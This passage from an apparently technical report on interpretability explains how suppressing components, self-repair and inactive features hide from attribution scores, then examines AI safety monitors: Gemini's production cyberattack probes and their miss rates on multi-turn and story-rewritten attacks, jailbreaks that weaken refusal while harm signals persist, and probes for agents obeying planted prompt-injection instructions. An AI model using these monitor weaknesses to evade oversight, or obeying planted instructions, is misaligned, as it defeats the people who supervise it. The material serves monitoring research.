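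The ratio rule nearly halved the distance for GPT-2 Small but increased it in three of the six cases. Removing edges with unstable signs increased the distance in four cases, although the same filter improved CPR in all six. Some of these edges may contribute to the model's computation, and a circuit may need them to behave like the whole network.

For the public test data, the team combined the ratio rule with integer programming, which chooses all the edges of a circuit at once instead of one at a time. CMD improved slightly in four cases (from 0.0308 to 0.0294 for GPT-2 Small, for example) and got worse in two. In the four that improved, adding the ratio rule to integer programming had not changed the validation score, so the rule probably contributed little to these gains.

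The organisers also ran a hidden test, which Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*. With all three techniques together, the entry had a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 Small on names, compared with 0.03 for ordinary EAP-IG. For Llama-3.1 on multiple-choice questions, its CMD was much worse, at 0.45 compared with 0.14. Arad and colleagues suggest that removing inconsistent components may make a circuit behave more like the whole model, but the validation scores for the filter don't support that as a general rule. Across all the entries, the organisers found that the best method depended on the metric.

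### Summing over positions

An edge can have a different score at every token in a prompt, and researchers usually add these scores together before ranking the edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can move an edge from the top of a ranking to the bottom. If an edge scores +100 at one position and close to −100 at another, the sum is near zero, and edges with small but consistent scores rank above it.

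To see how often cancellation matters in practice, they ranked the edges of GPT-2 Small on the name task in two ways. One ranking summed absolute scores over positions and prompts. The other summed signed scores over positions within each prompt and only then took absolute values. The rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. With the same method and different subsets of the data, only 3.9% differed, so sampling noise explains little of the disagreement.

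Their alternative gives each edge a separate score for each position, or for each stretch of text with the same role, such as the subject of the sentence. They tested it on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model has to supply a later year. The new circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges. But the method adds signed scores within a stretch of text and averages them over prompts, so some can still cancel.

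In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues measured how much of the attribution score is lost to cancellation. They used five Pythia models and a copying task with prompts of the form A B C D … A B C, where the right next token is D. They calculated an EAP-IG score for every edge at every position, then added each edge's signed scores across positions. This cancelled 7–13% of the total absolute score.

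Other tasks could easily lose more. The original and altered prompts in this experiment differed at only five positions, and 64–74% of the absolute score was at the position where the model makes its prediction, which left relatively little at the other positions to cancel against. The loss figure is also a total over edges, a few of which could cancel almost completely.

### Heat maps with both signs

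Class activation maps are heat maps of the parts of an image that support a classifier's label. They usually discard negative values, which mark the parts that count against the label. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, a method that keeps them. It works on vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch much like a token. BiCAM calculates how far each patch pushes the label's score up or down, weights this by the attention the patch receives, and adds up the results over the attention heads and the last two-thirds of the layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the elephant supports the label "tusker" and the zebra opposes it, while for the label "zebra" the signs reverse.

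Su and Luo then tested the rankings by blanking out patches one at a time. If a ranking is good, accuracy should fall quickly when the most important patches go first and slowly when the least important go first. The difference between these two results on ImageNet was 0.382 for BiCAM and 0.369 for the best earlier method. BiCAM also led on two datasets of multi-object images, by about 0.03.

On ImageNet, the whole improvement came from the test that removes the least important patches first. BiCAM ranks the patches that oppose the label lowest, and removing them should help the classifier. BiCAM therefore scores better on this test for identifying suppressors, but the test deletes them, much as CPR gives a higher score to a circuit that leaves them out.

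The negative regions are less precise than the positive ones. Su and Luo measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the positive regions overlapped with the outline of the labelled object and the negative regions with the outlines of the other objects. The positive regions scored 0.37 and the negative ones 0.26 on one dataset, and 0.30 and 0.11 on the other. BiCAM also adds signed values over heads and layers, so positive and negative values can cancel within a patch, as in the video heat maps of Trędowicz and colleagues.

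Keeping both signs also let the researchers compare the gross positive and negative totals. Adversarial attacks, small changes to an image designed to mislead a classifier, raised the ratio of positive to negative by 0.61 on average. The change in this ratio distinguished attacked images from clean ones fairly well (an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But calculating the change requires the clean original, which a system in normal use would not have.

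### When inputs cancel inside a neuron

Keeping every sign does not help if the method gives both sides a score of zero. Dejl, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability*, illustrate this with a single neuron that estimates the risk of a heart attack. The input x₁ is 1 if the patient has chest pain. The input x₂ is 1 if the pain gets worse with breathing and movement, which makes a heart problem less likely. The neuron's output is

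ReLU(0.9·x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. For a patient with both symptoms, the sum is −0.1 and the output is 0. A small change to either input leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are 0 and a gradient method gives both symptoms a score of zero. Integrated gradients do not help, because the sum stays negative all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both symptoms look irrelevant, yet without the second one the output would have been 0.9.

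Dejl and colleagues designed CAFE (Conflict-Aware Feature-wise Explanations) for such cases. It calculates separate positive and negative scores for every input. In this example, it gives chest pain +0.9 and the breathing symptom −0.9. The second score is −0.9 rather than −1 because there was only 0.9 to cancel. The two scores still add up to the neuron's output of zero, so CAFE shows the conflict without changing the total.

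Such conflicts seem to be common, at least in small networks. Dejl and colleagues found that an average of 49% of the neurons in the multilayer perceptrons they examined had conflicts that gradient methods ignore. They tested CAFE's explanations on synthetic models and seven tabular datasets, not on images or language, so the percentage may be quite different in a large language model. The neuron in their example resembles a silent feature, since something holds it at zero and it passes nothing to the output.

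### When an unsigned score is enough

A good reason to rank by magnitude is that it keeps components that harm performance, which a ranking of only positive scores would leave out. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* uses absolute scores so that its circuits include these components.

Large absolute scores are also a reasonable guide to where to look. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the original paper on EAP, compared its scores with the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand for the name task. Only six edges outside that circuit scored above 0.25 or below −0.25. An engineer with time to ablate only fifty of 10,000 edges would do well to start with the largest absolute scores, and the ablations would then show the direction of each effect.

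A wrong sign can do more harm than a missing one. If an engineer sees an unsigned 3.5 next to the cautious head in the email agent, they would naturally test the head next. If a noisy estimate wrongly shows +3.5, the engineer may disable the head to make the agent more careful, which will make the agent almost certain to send the email.

These reasons justify ranking by magnitude, but not deleting the sign. Researchers can order a list by absolute score and still print each sign next to its score, along with the share of resamples that agreed on it. Edges whose signs flip between samples need a closer look before being filtered out. Such an edge may do very little, or it may strongly promote the answer on some prompts and oppose it on others, as L24H5 does. Scoring each prompt separately would show which.

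## Why can suppression stay hidden even from signed measurements?

An engineer can still miss a suppressor after recording the sign of every score and scoring each prompt separately. Components respond to one another, so removing one may change the output far more or far less than its listed contribution. A component at zero also has no contribution to list, even if another part of the network is keeping it at zero.

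### Self-repair

If a researcher removes a promoter, a copy suppression head that was opposing the promoter's prediction has nothing left to suppress. The head's negative contribution shrinks, so the output changes less than expected and the promoter looks weaker than it was. This is one form of self-repair.

The following numbers are invented. They show contributions to the log-odds of Mary against John before and after a researcher removes a head that copies Mary's name:

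| Component (invented) | Normal run | Copying head removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copying head | +4.0 | 0 |
| Suppressing head | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| Backup head | +0.2 | +1.1 |
| Later MLP layers | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| **Net score** | **+3.0** | **+2.0** |

The copying head contributed 4.0 nats, but removing it costs only 1.0, because the later components gained 3.0 between them.

McDougall and colleagues measured this effect in GPT-2 Small on the name task. They removed the three name mover heads and recorded every later component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). The share of self-repair due to component c is

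share(c) = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

where the sum covers all the later components. In the invented table, the suppressing head's share is 1.2/3.0, or 40%. In GPT-2 Small, the two negative heads, L10H7 and L11H10, had a combined share of 39%.

Backup heads raise the score differently. They attend less to a name while the name movers are predicting it. When the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to the name more and raise its logit, while the negative heads only lower it less. Both changes increase Mary's score, but only the negative heads were lowering it in the normal run. The net score after an ablation doesn't separate the two changes.

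The 39% figure comes from one narrow task in one small model, so we probably shouldn't expect the same share elsewhere. McDougall and colleagues also found that the residual stream direction that represents the predicted name had little effect on self-repair, so the negative heads may be responding to some other signal from the name movers.

### Direct and indirect effects

A component's direct effect is its influence on the logits without passing through later components, and its indirect effect is its influence through those components. In the invented table, the copying head has a direct effect of +4.0 and an indirect effect of −3.0, for a total of +1.0. If the later components had offset the full 4.0, the total would have been zero, and the head would have appeared to do nothing when ablated.

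Direct contributions and ablations can give the same head opposite signs. A head with a direct effect of +1 and an indirect effect of −2 is a promoter in a table of direct contributions, but a suppressor in an ablation study, where its total effect is −1. Both results are correct, because only the ablation includes the indirect effect.

Direct attribution captures L10H7's effect fairly well because most of that head's effect on the model's loss goes straight to the logits. It is less accurate for the middle-layer heads in Qwen3-4B, which act mostly through later components.

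### Whether the opposition was there before the ablation

Ablation studies don't show whether later components start to compensate after the ablation or were already pushing the other way. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to settle this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by weakening a signal gradually instead of deleting it.

They asked four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, whether short statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. Write a for a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ for its activation on the partner, m for the midpoint and Δ for a′ − a. The researchers set the activation to

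m − (λ/2)·Δ

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal activation. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement it was given, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's activation.

A later component that only reacts to damage would keep a steady contribution until the core's signal had weakened past some point, and then change. One that always responds in proportion to the core would follow a straight line:

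E(λ) = own + γλ

Here, E is the component's total effect on the verdict, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is the slope. The researchers tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons and similarly small units. The slope was clearly different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect fit). One neuron in Gemma-2-9B opposed the right verdict by 2.1 nats in normal runs, summed over the true and false versions, but supported it by up to 3.9 nats when the researchers pushed the core's signal far enough the other way.

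This is good evidence that much of the opposition exists before anyone removes anything. But a negative slope means only that a component's contribution rises as the core's signal weakens. A backup head that contributes 0 in a normal run and +1 at λ = 0 also has a negative slope. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. That counts against the idea that these heads switch on only after damage, but it doesn't show that all seven were opposing Mary beforehand.

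The dose also shows that an ablation's effect can depend heavily on the value chosen as "neutral". Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past the neuron's value on the false one. On the false statement the dose is +2, so zeroing the neuron makes its signal for "false" stronger than normal. Replacing the activation with the pair's average, 4, gives a dose of zero, but the average over a whole dataset will differ from the midpoint of many individual pairs.

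Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the slopes from the model's weights. The more closely a later component's input weights matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be (a rank correlation of 0.73). The weights predict only the size of the slope, so researchers can use them to decide where to look for opposition but not to tell which components are opposing. The experiments covered only true-or-false answers in the four larger models, and the linear relationship held only for doses between −1 and 1.

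### Layers that undo each other's work

Opposition of this kind may be routine in transformers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors was about −0.2 (−1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones). That is large in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where two random vectors would almost always score within 0.05 of zero. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the pattern.

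To check that each layer was responding to the one before it, the team scaled a layer's output up or down before it reached the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew and shrank roughly in proportion. It removed almost exactly what the previous layer had added along some directions and reinforced the addition along others.

A table of direct contributions could list both halves of such a reversal as large entries with opposite signs, even though together they barely change the output. Large gross totals therefore don't always reflect competition between two actions. How often this happens is unclear, because Patrawala and colleagues compared whole vectors and did not measure how much of each reversal affected the log-odds of any particular output.

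### A model whose contributions match removals

It is possible to build a language model without this gap between contributions and removals. Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, started from an earlier design, the Backpack, which gives every word several fixed "sense" vectors. An ordinary transformer reads the text and assigns each sense of each word a weight, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

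logit of a token = Σ (weight of a sense) × (match between that sense's vector and the token)

The original Backpack allows only positive weights, so context can shrink a sense's weight toward zero but cannot make the sense count against a prediction. The new version computes each weight as the difference between two attention maps, which allows negative weights. In this version, the river sense of "bank" had a weight of −0.50 in a sentence about finance and −0.10 in a sentence about a river. In the original version, the weight was about the same in both sentences, at +0.06 and +0.07.

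The sign of a contribution to a token's score depends on both the sign of the weight and whether the sense's vector points toward or away from that token. A negative weight therefore lowers the scores of tokens the sense would normally predict and raises the scores of any that its vector points away from.

At each of 300 positions in a text, the team removed the ten senses with the largest contributions, one at a time, and compared each change in the logit with the listed contribution. In every version with a plain weighted sum, the change matched the contribution to numerical precision. When the team added an MLP after the sum, the rank correlation between contributions and removal effects fell to 0.77 for the original weights and 0.82 for the signed ones, and the typical contribution was wrong by 43–48%. Removing all ten senses together lowered the correct token's log-probability by more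 than 3 nats, so most of them were probably promoters. The accuracy for suppressors in the MLP versions could therefore be different.

One MLP was enough to cause errors of this size, and an ordinary transformer has one in every layer, so direct contributions are unlikely to predict the effects of removals any better there.

The exact match also holds only when someone removes a sense and leaves the other weights unchanged. Deleting the word from the text would change those weights too, because the transformer would compute them from a different sentence. The contributions show how each sense affected the prediction, but not why the transformer gave it that weight.

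Skianis and colleagues also found a case where ablation exaggerates the importance of negative weights. Removing them all from a trained model raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 23.5 to 350, because the model had come to rely on them. A model trained without negative weights from the start did nearly as well as the original, with a perplexity of 24.6.

The design is somewhat less accurate than an ordinary transformer of the same size, which reached a perplexity of 21.1. The largest version had 350 million parameters, and the advantage of signed weights over positive ones shrank as the models grew.

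### Two reasons for a zero

Interaction distorts the scores of active components, but a silent feature has no score to distort. In the email agent, a learned feature for unfamiliar recipients might be at zero because the recipient is familiar or because another feature is suppressing it, and the engineer would probably want to know which.

Features usually become active only when their input passes a threshold. With invented numbers and a threshold of 2, the two cases look like this:

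| Feature (invented) | Input from promoters | Input from suppressors | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not driven | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Held down | +6 | −5 | +1 | 0 |

An attribution graph shows features that are active on the prompt, so it has no node for either of these features. A linear probe on feature activations multiplies each activation by a weight, so both features contribute zero. Yet if the suppressors stopped firing, the first feature would stay at zero and the second would become strongly active.

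On a typical prompt, about 99% of the features in a sparse autoencoder or transcoder are inactive, so nobody can inspect them all by hand. Comparing two prompts can reveal an inactive feature. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are missing from an attribution graph for the question about Michael Jordan but active for the one about Michael Batkin. This works if someone already knows which second prompt to try. Anthropic's researchers have acknowledged that inactive features are a limitation of attribution graphs.

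### Counterfactual Activation Potential

*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) proposes a score, Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP), for finding features that matter for refusing harmful requests but that other features suppress. CAP combines three measurements of a feature f.

Encoder alignment measures how strongly the residual stream points in the direction that activates the feature:

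α = e · r

Here, e is the feature's input vector in the transcoder and r is the residual stream, averaged over the positions in the prompt.

Suppression strength adds up the negative influence of the active features:

γ = Σ |w_s| · a_s

The sum runs over every active feature s with a negative connection to f, where w_s is the strength of that connection and a_s is the average activation of s.

Safety criticality is the fraction of refusals that depend on the feature:

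SC = (refusals that turn into compliance when f is ablated) / (refusals tested)

The researchers average α and γ over the prompts that the model refused, and convert each average into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean for that model's safety-critical features. The final score is the product:

CAP = z(α) × z(γ) × SC

They calculated it for five models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B. For the three that developers had trained to follow instructions (both Qwen3 models and Gemma-3-4B-IT), they then compared harmful requests that the model refused with versions of the same requests that it answered. In each model, they reported ten features. The highest-scoring of these changed as follows when the model answered:

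| Model | Suppression strength | Feature's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.0 times as high | −80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.2 times as high | −60% |
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 2.3 times as high | −33% |

Twenty of the thirty features lost activation, and suppression rose for nineteen of those. Of the ten features that gained activation, suppression rose for only two. A list of the features active on the answered requests would show at most that some features had weakened, not how suppression had changed.

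The results for Gemma-2-2B, which has no instruction training, are much less consistent. Suppression rose to between 3.2 and 6.6 times its earlier level for all ten features examined, but only three lost activation and five gained it. Swain and Dutta attribute this partly to features that become active only while the model writes its answer, and partly to the answered prompts being longer. The measure of suppression strength is also incomplete because it counts only negative influences. It can rise because more features are active, even when positive influences rise more.

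### What the score can miss

Swain and Dutta say CAP is high only when a feature has strong alignment, strong suppression and high criticality. The formula does not guarantee this, because it multiplies the three values and two negative z-scores have a positive product. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, the highest-scoring feature in the comparison has an alignment of −0.72, a suppression strength of −0.68 and a criticality of 0.72, which gives a CAP of 0.35. Its suppression on refused prompts was below average, as was that of 17 of the 30 top-ranked features in Gemma-3-4B-IT, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B. The four highest-scoring features in Gemma-3-4B-IT do have two positive z-scores, but they are not among the ten in the comparison. The measured rises in suppression seem to be better evidence than the ranking.

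Encoder alignment can also hide suppression because it is a net score. The residual stream already includes the suppressors' output, so strong drive and strong suppression can cancel before anyone measures the alignment. Both features in the invented table have a net input of +1, although one has six times the drive of the other. Suppression strength is the only part of CAP that distinguishes them. Listing each feature's positive and negative inputs separately would show the difference more directly.

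The method also can't find a feature that is never active, such as one that other features hold at zero on every prompt. Its first step looks for features that are active more often and more strongly on refused prompts than on harmless ones, and the ablation then uses refused prompts on which the candidate feature is active.

Measuring criticality requires an intervention, so it can't be done from a single run alone. For each feature, the tests used up to 100 prompts and took about twelve minutes for Qwen3-8B on a high-end chip. A developer could measure criticality in advance and measure only alignment and suppression while the model is running, but the stored criticality value might become outdated after further training.

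The tools add two more sources of error. A suppressed feature could be part of the transcoder's reconstruction error. The connections between features are also calculated from fixed weights, so they leave out influence that passes through attention or intermediate features. Swain and Dutta checked the connections by intervention, but only for some features.

A large suppression strength may also have no particular function. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) studied images that excite and inhibit the same feature at once. Networks often store more features than they have neurons (superposition), which makes unrelated features interfere with each other. Small networks that computed the absolute values of six numbers showed no interference with twelve hidden neurons. With fewer, an input often both excited and inhibited outputs unrelated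 to it, and the negative weights were cancelling this noise.

Hamblin and colleagues found that, in the deeper layers of an image classifier, the same images strongly excited and inhibited many different features, as we would expect from interference. Interference could also partly explain the rise in suppression for all ten features in Gemma-2-2B, although nobody has tested this.

Some evidence suggests that CAP's measurements contain information that activations lack. In Gemma-2-2B, a probe on the alignment, suppression and criticality of 50 features separated refused prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a probe on the same features' activations. But the probe relied more on alignment than on suppression, and criticality added nothing. Much of the improvement may therefore come from information about how close each feature was to its threshold, which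 an activation of zero doesn't show.

Finding a suppressed feature also doesn't fully explain why a model answered. Restoring the activation of one feature in Gemma-2-2B brought back the refusal in only 27 of 182 cases, so refusal in this model probably depends on several features.

### When an absence is evidence

A suppressor can matter when it is silent for an ordinary reason too. If a network has learned that a certain sign counts against an answer, the absence of that sign makes the answer more likely. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

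f(input with the concept) < f(input without it)

In one example, a small network classifies whether an image contains a green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" has a positive connection to red and blue pixels and a negative connection to green ones. When the network correctly outputs "no green pixel", an attribution method highlights the red and blue pixels because they are the only ones it can score, even though the real reason for the answer is the absence of green pixels.

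Calculating the score for the same output on images from other classes reveals the suppressor. On an image with a green pixel, the pixel gets a negative score for "no green pixel". Finding the missing row requires a second input, as it did with the two questions about Michael Jordan and Michael Batkin.

Hesse and colleagues then looked for encoded absences in networks trained on ordinary photographs. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random one and 0.94 with a patch from the images that activated the unit least. In ResNet-50, the figures were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer. Units that responded to one breed of dog often responded negatively to parts of a similar breed, which would help the network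 tell the two apart.

A bias can remain if a correction overlooks the network's use of a feature's absence as evidence. The team trained a network to classify skin lesions, using images in which every benign lesion appeared next to a coloured patch. The network learned to look for the patch. Penalising it for using the patch as evidence for "benign" helped on ordinary images, but the network still treated a missing patch as evidence for "malignant". When the patches appeared next to malignant lesions instead, it classified only 17% of those lesions correctly. Penalising both uses raised this to 43%.

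Hesse and colleagues conclude that the second penalty removed the bias, because average accuracy on images without patches rose to 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. The 43% suggests that some bias remained, since the same network correctly classified 88% of malignant lesions without a patch.

One way to score an absent contribution in a language model is to measure contributions from an average instead of from zero. Suppose the email agent's cautious head contributes −1.5 nats on average over many emails, and nothing when the recipient is familiar. The familiar recipient has no effect through this head when measured from zero, but adds 1.5 nats in favour of sending the email when measured from the average. The second number depends on which emails went into the average, and it would be the same whether the head contributed nothing because the recipient was familiar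 or because another component was suppressing it.

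## Do current monitors show the opposing pressures on an action?

A researcher looking for a suppressor can rerun a prompt as often as necessary. A monitor on a deployed agent usually has to work from one run and use little compute, so many developers use a probe that turns the model's activations into a single score. The probe combines evidence for and against the action, but the monitor usually reports only the final score.

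### The score of a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation vector x by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a constant b:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

With the usual training method, s is the log-odds the probe assigns to its label, such as "harmful" rather than "harmless". Positive terms raise the log-odds and negative terms lower them, so the score is already a signed sum.

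The same score also splits by component. If the probe reads the residual stream, x is the sum of the embedding e and the outputs of all earlier components:

s = w·e + w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + b

This is direct logit attribution with the probe's direction in place of the direction that separates two tokens. A developer who stored the components' outputs could list what raised the score and what lowered it with little extra computation. But the list would explain the probe's label rather than the agent's action, since a component can raise the harm score without making the agent less likely to act. It would also omit silent features, which is why Swain and Dutta proposed Counterfactual Activation Potential.

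Most monitors report only a total score, in which evidence for and against the label cancels out. Many also keep only the highest-scoring part of a text, which discards the evidence against the label. Developers tend to train a probe to recognise one concept, such as harm, so its score gives little information about other influences on the action.

### Google DeepMind's production probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its findings shaped the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini. Because the probes use activations the model already computes, they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model read each prompt.

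The simplest version averages a linear score over all n tokens in the prompt:

f = (1/n) Σ w·xⱼ

This is still a signed sum, with one term per token. It works badly on long prompts, because a short harmful request among several code repositories hardly changes the average. The team therefore tried taking a maximum instead:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Here, yⱼ is a token's activation after a small MLP, and each vₕ is a learned direction that gives every token a score. The probe adds up the highest score from each direction. The probe the team finally selected slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average of the scores in each window and keeps the highest average.

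| Classifier | How it combines tokens | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, switched to maxima for testing | Maximum | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Selected probe | Highest window average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe found by AlphaEvolve | Maximum and minimum | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
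| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Reads the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Taking the maximum discards every lower score. Suppose one window scores +3 because it contains a request for exploit code, and another scores −4 because it shows that the user is testing their own server. The maximum is +3 with or without the second score. The information about the server may still have affected the first score, if the model's attention carried it into the activations where the user makes the request. But a maximum can never fall as a prompt gets longer, which probably explains much of the 44% false alarm rate.

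The fourth probe in the table came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results. This probe keeps both the lowest and highest values of each of its internal scores across the prompt. It performed about as well as the selected probe, so keeping both extremes does not seem to reduce accuracy. But Kramár and colleagues did not test the effect of keeping the minimum separately from the probe's other changes. Also, a low internal score counts against harm only if the final weights make it do so.

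The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, which makes it look better than some of the individual results. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

Sending the selected probe's uncertain cases, about 8% of prompts, to the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either classifier alone. But the probe's final score alone determined which cases were sent, and a middling score can mean either little evidence or strong evidence on both sides. Gross totals for each side would distinguish the two, and a developer could then send every conflicted prompt for review.

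### Recognising harm without refusing

A harm probe measures one reason to refuse, but it may not predict whether the model will refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that recognising harm and refusing are different things inside the model.

Researchers compared activations in Llama and Qwen models at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting markers after the instruction. The informative cases were mistakes, where the model had accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the instruction, accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled other accepted requests. Wrongly refused harmless requests resembled other harmless requests at the earlier position and other refused requests at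 the later one. This suggests that activations at the earlier position reflect whether the request is harmful, while those at the later position reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then tested the difference by intervention. They added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although that direction makes the model refuse without the extra question.

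This helps explain some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Some weakened the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stayed strong. A monitor based on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of successful jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, reached a similar result with a detector that needs no training. It selects places in the network where activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, and combines the top few into a score. For comparison, they counted each of the model's own refusals as a "harmful" classification. Across ten datasets, the detector's average F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.853 for Gemma-2B, against 0.470 for refusals. For Llama-3-8B,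 which refuses more reliably, the figures were 0.888 and 0.797.

The gap was largest on some of the jailbreak datasets. On one, Gemma-2B's refusals scored 0.270 and the detector scored 0.976. Harm-related activations therefore often persist when refusal fails, but not always enough to be useful. In Llama-2-7B, the detector did slightly worse than the model's refusals on two jailbreak datasets.

When the choice is between "comply" and "refuse", these activations are evidence of a suppressor of "comply", but the model may comply even when that suppressor is active. A high harm score is a good reason to block a request whatever the model is about to do. But it can't show whether the model will comply or, if it does, what outweighed the harm signal.

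### Exposure and commitment

Agents have the same problem with instructions that an attacker plants in their data, such as a calendar entry that tells the agent to delete a file. A monitor may notice the planted instruction (exposure) or predict that the agent will obey it (commitment). Sinha (2026) showed in *Exposure Is Not Commitment* that a monitor can detect exposure almost perfectly but predict commitment badly.

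The main test had 280 cases based on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. In 240 of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct read a planted instruction, then chose an unsafe tool in 141 cases and stayed safe in 99. The other 40 cases were clean, with no planted instruction. A typical training method puts the 141 unsafe cases in one class and the remaining 139 in the other. Sinha compared this with training only on the 240 attacked cases, where only the model's response differs.

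The scores below are AUROCs. "Exposure" means telling the attacked but safe cases from the clean ones, and "commitment" means telling the unsafe cases from the attacked but safe ones before the action takes place:

| Monitor | Training cases | Exposure | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe, nearest average | All 280 | 1.000 | 0.672 |
| Verbal description of activations | All 280 | 0.817 | 0.556 |
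| The model's own forecast | None | 0.985 | 0.615 |
| Activation probe, nearest average | Attacked only | – | 0.763 |
| Activation probe, logistic | Attacked only | – | 0.853 |
| Weighted word counts in the prompt, logistic | Attacked only | – | 0.855 |
| Word counts in the prompt, naive Bayes | Attacked only | – | 0.793 |
| Verbal description of activations | Attacked only | – | 0.570 |

The "nearest average" probe compares an activation with the average activation for each class. The verbal descriptions come from a separate network that translates activations into text. For the forecast, the model read the same prompt and rated how likely it was to comply.

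The first probe raised an early alarm in all 141 unsafe cases, but it also raised one in all 99 attacked cases where the agent stayed safe. Its alarms therefore don't show whether the pressures against the unsafe action were strong enough to prevent it.

Training on attacked cases helped the logistic probe a good deal, but it did no better than a simple classifier that used only the words in the prompt. On user tasks absent from the training data, the scores fell to 0.795 for the probe and 0.780 for the text classifier. The signal may therefore come largely from visible features of the situation rather than from a decision that only the activations reveal.

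The effect of the training cases also varied between models. A probe Sinha trained on all cases in OLMo-2-7B detected both exposure and commitment. In Mistral-7B, the same method detected commitment but ranked clean cases above attacked cases that stayed safe, with an exposure score of 0.282. Most of the "safe" examples for Mistral contained a planted instruction, so the probe may have learned to associate such instructions with safety. Probes trained on attacked cases predicted commitment well in both models, scoring 0.912 and 0.896. All three models have about seven billion parameters, and the attackers were not trying to evade the monitor.

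Even a good commitment score is a net score, so it doesn't distinguish agents that the planted instruction hardly affected from agents that narrowly resisted it. Splitting the logistic probe's score by component might distinguish them, but Sinha reports only the totals.

### Lacking evidence or demanding more of it

Behaviour can also show something about opposing pressures, without access to activations. An agent that holds back too often may be unable to tell when action is warranted, or it may be able to tell but require unusually strong evidence before acting. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the agent's ability to tell and of how much evidence it requires.

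Let H be the hit rate, the share of warranted actions that the agent takes, and F the false alarm rate, the share of unwarranted actions that it takes. The function z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well the agent separates the two kinds of case. The criterion measures how much evidence the agent requires before acting, and a positive value means the agent is cautious.

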